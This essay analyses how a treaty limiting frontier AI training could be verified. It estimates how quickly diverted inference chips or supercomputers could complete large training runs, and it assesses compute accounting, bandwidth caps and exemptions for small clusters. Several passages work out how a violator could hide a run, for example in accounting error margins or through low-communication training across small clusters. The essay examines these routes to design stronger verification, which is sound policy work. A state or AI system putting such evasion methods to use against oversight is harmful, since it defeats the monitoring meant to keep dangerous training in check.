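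Suppose a run needs 10²⁷ operations, and an operator diverts 10% of a declared inference fleet of 200,000 chips. If each chip delivers 4 PFLOPs of useful FP8 compute, the 20,000 diverted chips perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Lucid Computing assumes about 4 PFLOPs for the GB200, but that figure is nearly four times what Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3, so it better describes newer chips. The last column of the table uses Nvidia's measurement.

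| Penalty | A case with roughly this penalty | Time at 4 PFLOPs per chip | Time on GB200s at 1.05 PFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cluster built for pretraining | 145 days | 1.5 years |
| 1.3 | Several clusters joined by slow links | 190 days | 2 years |
| 3 | Large run over 50-gigabit links between racks | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 100 | Scher and Thiergart's goal for a cap | 40 years | 150 years |

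The run would take nearly ten years on all 10,752 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer if each performed 304 trillion operations per second, the speed measured when training Apertus. P is 1 here because that speed already includes the machine's inefficiency. Alps trains models fairly efficiently but is too small, while a large fleet can finish the run even with a penalty of 1.3 or even 3.

### How large frontier runs are

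The round figure of 10²⁷ is close to the best public estimates for the largest runs of late 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers about 10²⁷ reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter assumes that 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, ran for three months at 40% of their FP8 peak.

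That utilization is probably too high. DeepSeek-V3 reached about 20% of the FP8 peak, which would cut the commenter's estimate from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to around 6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some models near the frontier need much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more without contradicting the statement.

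A verifier therefore needs to plan for two sizes of training run. A run of 10²⁷ would match the largest known models. A run of 10²⁶ would take a tenth of the time and could still produce a very capable model. In the example above, 20,000 chips with no penalty would finish the smaller run in two weeks.

### A real fleet and the largest scientific machines

Companies don't publish the size of their inference fleets, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. If the same split held in December, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were running inference.

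The next table assumes that OpenAI diverted 10% of these and that each delivered 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta's H100s did for Llama 3. It also assumes that the scientific machines have no other users. Aurora's speed comes from its weather model, JUPITER's from Apertus, and the speeds of El Capitan, Frontier and Fugaku from the MFU ranges estimated earlier. The times exclude interruptions.

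| Hardware | Useful speed (10¹⁸ operations/s) | Run of 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of OpenAI's inference compute, end of 2025 | 35 | 33 days | 11 months |
| El Capitan | 11–15 | 2.5–3.5 months | 2–3 years |
| Aurora | 10 | 4 months | 3 years |
| JUPITER | 7.2 | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| Frontier | 2.4–4 | 9–16 months | 8–13 years |
| Alps | 3.3 | 12 months | 9.7 years |
| Fugaku | 0.65 | 5 years | 49 years |

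The OpenAI row is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the whole fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the larger run could take from 9 to 15 months. The estimate is also a year old. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its inference fleet grew in proportion, a tenth of it could now finish the larger run in under four months.

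Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. Within a year, no scientific machine in the table could train a model of the largest size alone, but El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER could each complete a 10²⁶ run comfortably, and Alps could barely do so. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together would need about 13 to 16 months for a 10²⁷ run. But an agreement might make longer runs worthwhile, since a violator whose competitors had stopped would have less reason to hurry.

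These times would shrink if a treaty froze the size of permitted runs but let fleets grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, the same share of a fleet would become 7.5 times as useful each year, which would offset a 100-fold penalty in a little over two years. A treaty that halted frontier training would probably slow algorithmic progress, but perhaps not chip sales.

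### Costs that the formula omits

At 400 trillion operations per second per H100, a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 690 million H100-hours. At the $2 per hour used earlier, that costs $1.4 billion. A penalty of 3 raises the cost to $4.2 billion, and a penalty of 100 raises it to $139 billion. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. A leading company or a rich state can therefore afford a penalty of 3, but a penalty of 100 would cost almost three times what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

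The operator also loses whatever the chips would otherwise have earned, which could exceed the rental price if it has to turn customers away. But operators build their fleets for peak demand. On the day covered by DeepSeek's report, its average use was 18% below its peak, so in principle it could have given up a tenth of its chip-hours without refusing a request.

Scientific supercomputers have less spare capacity. Training the Apertus language model took over 6 million GPU-hours, about 6% of what the Alps supercomputer can provide in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of Alps for a year, and the climate scientists and physicists who use it would notice. On El Capitan, the same run would displace about three months of nuclear weapons simulations, which a government might accept if it valued the model enough.

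Converting a cluster can require anything from a software change to a new network costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments could cost more than the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that had to find a new training recipe might therefore need at least twice the compute in the table, although one that reused a known recipe could avoid much of the extra compute.

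Staff are hard to price, but Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on three well-known models or model families:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define these roles differently, and the lists probably leave out people who build and maintain data centers. The salaries are small compared with the cost of the chips. The number of people matters more, because any of them could tell a verifier about a forbidden run. A smaller team might be enough, since the Apertus report credits only 28 people for infrastructure and pretraining, and Baker and colleagues note that automation could reduce the number further.

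### Whether a machine's layout is evidence

Scher and Thiergart name two main ways to show that a cluster is not carrying out a large training run. The operator can show that the cluster is incapable of such a run, or that enough of its chip-hours went to something else. They would first exclude incapable hardware, then check how the rest was used.

They don't extend this treatment to today's inference chips, which they say "are not all sufficiently limited". They would like chips designed to be bad at training, but they expect development and testing to take at least two years and concede that this may be "effectively impossible" against a capable state. The TPU 8i supports their caution, because its penalty of 1 to about 1.25 would add at most a few months to an 11-month training run.

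They also judge that if a run were split among 20 data centers with 100,000 H100s in total, a 30% increase in cost would be well within the budget of a state that wanted to break an agreement. By the formula, those chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ operations in one place, and about 380 days with the 30% penalty.

For layout to be convincing evidence, the penalty has to be much larger. If an operator could divert at most 10% of OpenAI's inference compute, a penalty of 11 would stretch the run of 10²⁷ to ten years. If it could divert the whole fleet, the same delay would require a penalty of 110. Scher and Thiergart's goal of 100 is about right for the largest models but too low for smaller ones. With a penalty of 100, the whole fleet could complete a run of 10²⁶ in 11 months, but OpenAI would have to stop serving all its customers for that time, which a verifier would almost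 certainly notice.

### Checking use directly

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) separates two tasks that a treaty would involve. Completeness means accounting for every GPU that could train a model, and correctness means confirming that the known chips are used as declared. The paper addresses completeness by tracking electricity on the national grid, and assumes that some inspection regime will handle correctness at declared sites. A declared purpose describes how chips are used, so even a perfect map of the world's data centers couldn't confirm it.

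Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier has to check how a cluster is actually used. It would test whether the operator did the work it declared and whether that work followed the rules, then look for undeclared work on known clusters and for hidden clusters. They call workload classification, which uses measurements such as power draw to tell training from serving, too coarse to complete any of these tasks in full. Scher and Thiergart are slightly more hopeful about classification, provided inspectors get temporary access to the code and can record what approved work looks like on the same chips.

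The central method in Baker and colleagues' proposal is compute accounting. The verifier counts the chip-hours that a cluster had available and subtracts those that the declared work explains. One version calculates the explained part as

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier confirms the declared operations separately, for example by rerunning samples of the work. It also has to assume an MFU, which should be high so that an efficient operator can't hide spare capacity.

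This assumption can leave a large gap even when the operator is honest. Suppose a fleet of 200,000 chips serves users at 20% of peak, and the verifier believes a well-run fleet could reach 25%. The declared work then accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours, which leaves the equivalent of 40,000 chips unaccounted for. At 4 PFLOP/s each, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 72 days. To rule out such a run within a year at a penalty of 1.3, the verifier would have to account for about 95% of the fleet's chip-hours, or 99.5% for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

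Baker and colleagues acknowledge these error margins and suggest helping operators become more efficient or comparing the chips' power and network patterns with those expected from the declared work. They add that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. The same percentage error becomes more dangerous as fleets grow, because a small share of the fleet becomes enough for a frontier run. A bandwidth cap that slowed training on the unexplained chips by a factor of 100 would turn the 72 days into about 20 years, and an accounting error of 20% would matter much less.

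Many of the technical methods aren't ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They expect the three that use devices in or around the chips to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which governments could start using sooner. Lucid Computing, which is developing a cap, concedes that network taps combined with rerunning the work would give stronger guarantees if done correctly, but it prefers the cap because a cap is simpler to install.

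Scientific machines need different checks, because a simulation leaves no model to evaluate. Baker and colleagues list several options for ordinary computing on AI chips. The operator could move the work to chips that aren't specialized for AI, or do the task with a neural network so that the usual AI checks apply. The verifier could use a test designed for the particular simulation, classify the work from its code or data movement, or inspect it openly if it isn't sensitive. Open inspection would suit a climate model on Alps or JUPITER. Moving the work to other chips would make little sense for these machines, because they get most of their speed from their GPUs.

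### Leaving poorly connected chips out

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a treaty can't safely exempt small clusters with slow links to the outside, because low-communication training could combine them into a frontier-scale run. Treaty designers would like such an exemption because monitoring every chip would be expensive and intrusive. The paper recommends registering clusters by memory as well as compute, and adding whistleblower programs, inspections and conventional intelligence work.

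The formula supports his concern if the penalty stays moderate. At a penalty of 3, a one-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 240,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. An exemption that covered 2% of that total would leave enough chips for the run, however small each cluster was, and 0.2% would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty would therefore have to limit total exempt hardware as well as the size of each cluster.

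The penalty for thousands of small groups is unknown. Covenant-72B, the largest of the public low-communication runs described earlier, used about 1/2,000 of 10²⁷ operations, so Rahman's conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. But the published penalties at smaller scales are low, so a verifier who waited for proof at full scale would be taking a considerable risk.

Registering memory makes sense because each group in low-communication training normally has to hold a complete training state in memory. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, but would then have to track more chips and intrude on more owners.

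Others doubt any such threshold will hold. Ansari cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that network restrictions are "increasingly questionable" as training needs less bandwidth. He also cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Mueller's argument is strongest for small models. The largest runs still need at least tens of thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few factories, so a treaty could track those chips without controlling every computer.

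### Keeping AI away from military and other computing

Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because governments would resist inspections there. For similar reasons, they prefer tracking AI chips to inspecting every data center. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI, and some of those sites run classified government networks. They also suggest encouraging universities and small companies to move their chips into large shared data centers, so inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

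The advice is easy to follow for new commercial fleets, because an inference cluster doesn't need to be on a military base. It is much harder for existing laboratories. El Capitan is the most capable training machine among the supercomputers in the table, and its main work is secret. Each of its chips combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU, so nobody can move the AI hardware to another building. If El Capitan were exempt from inspection, there would be little room for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP about every three months.

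Newer public machines such as JUPITER are also increasingly used for both science and AI, since sharing one machine saves money. To make a declaration of scientific use easy to verify, governments could run open science and AI on inspected machines and buy separate, smaller systems for classified work. By the formula, a classified machine with an eighth of El Capitan's speed would need at least about two years for 10²⁶ operations.
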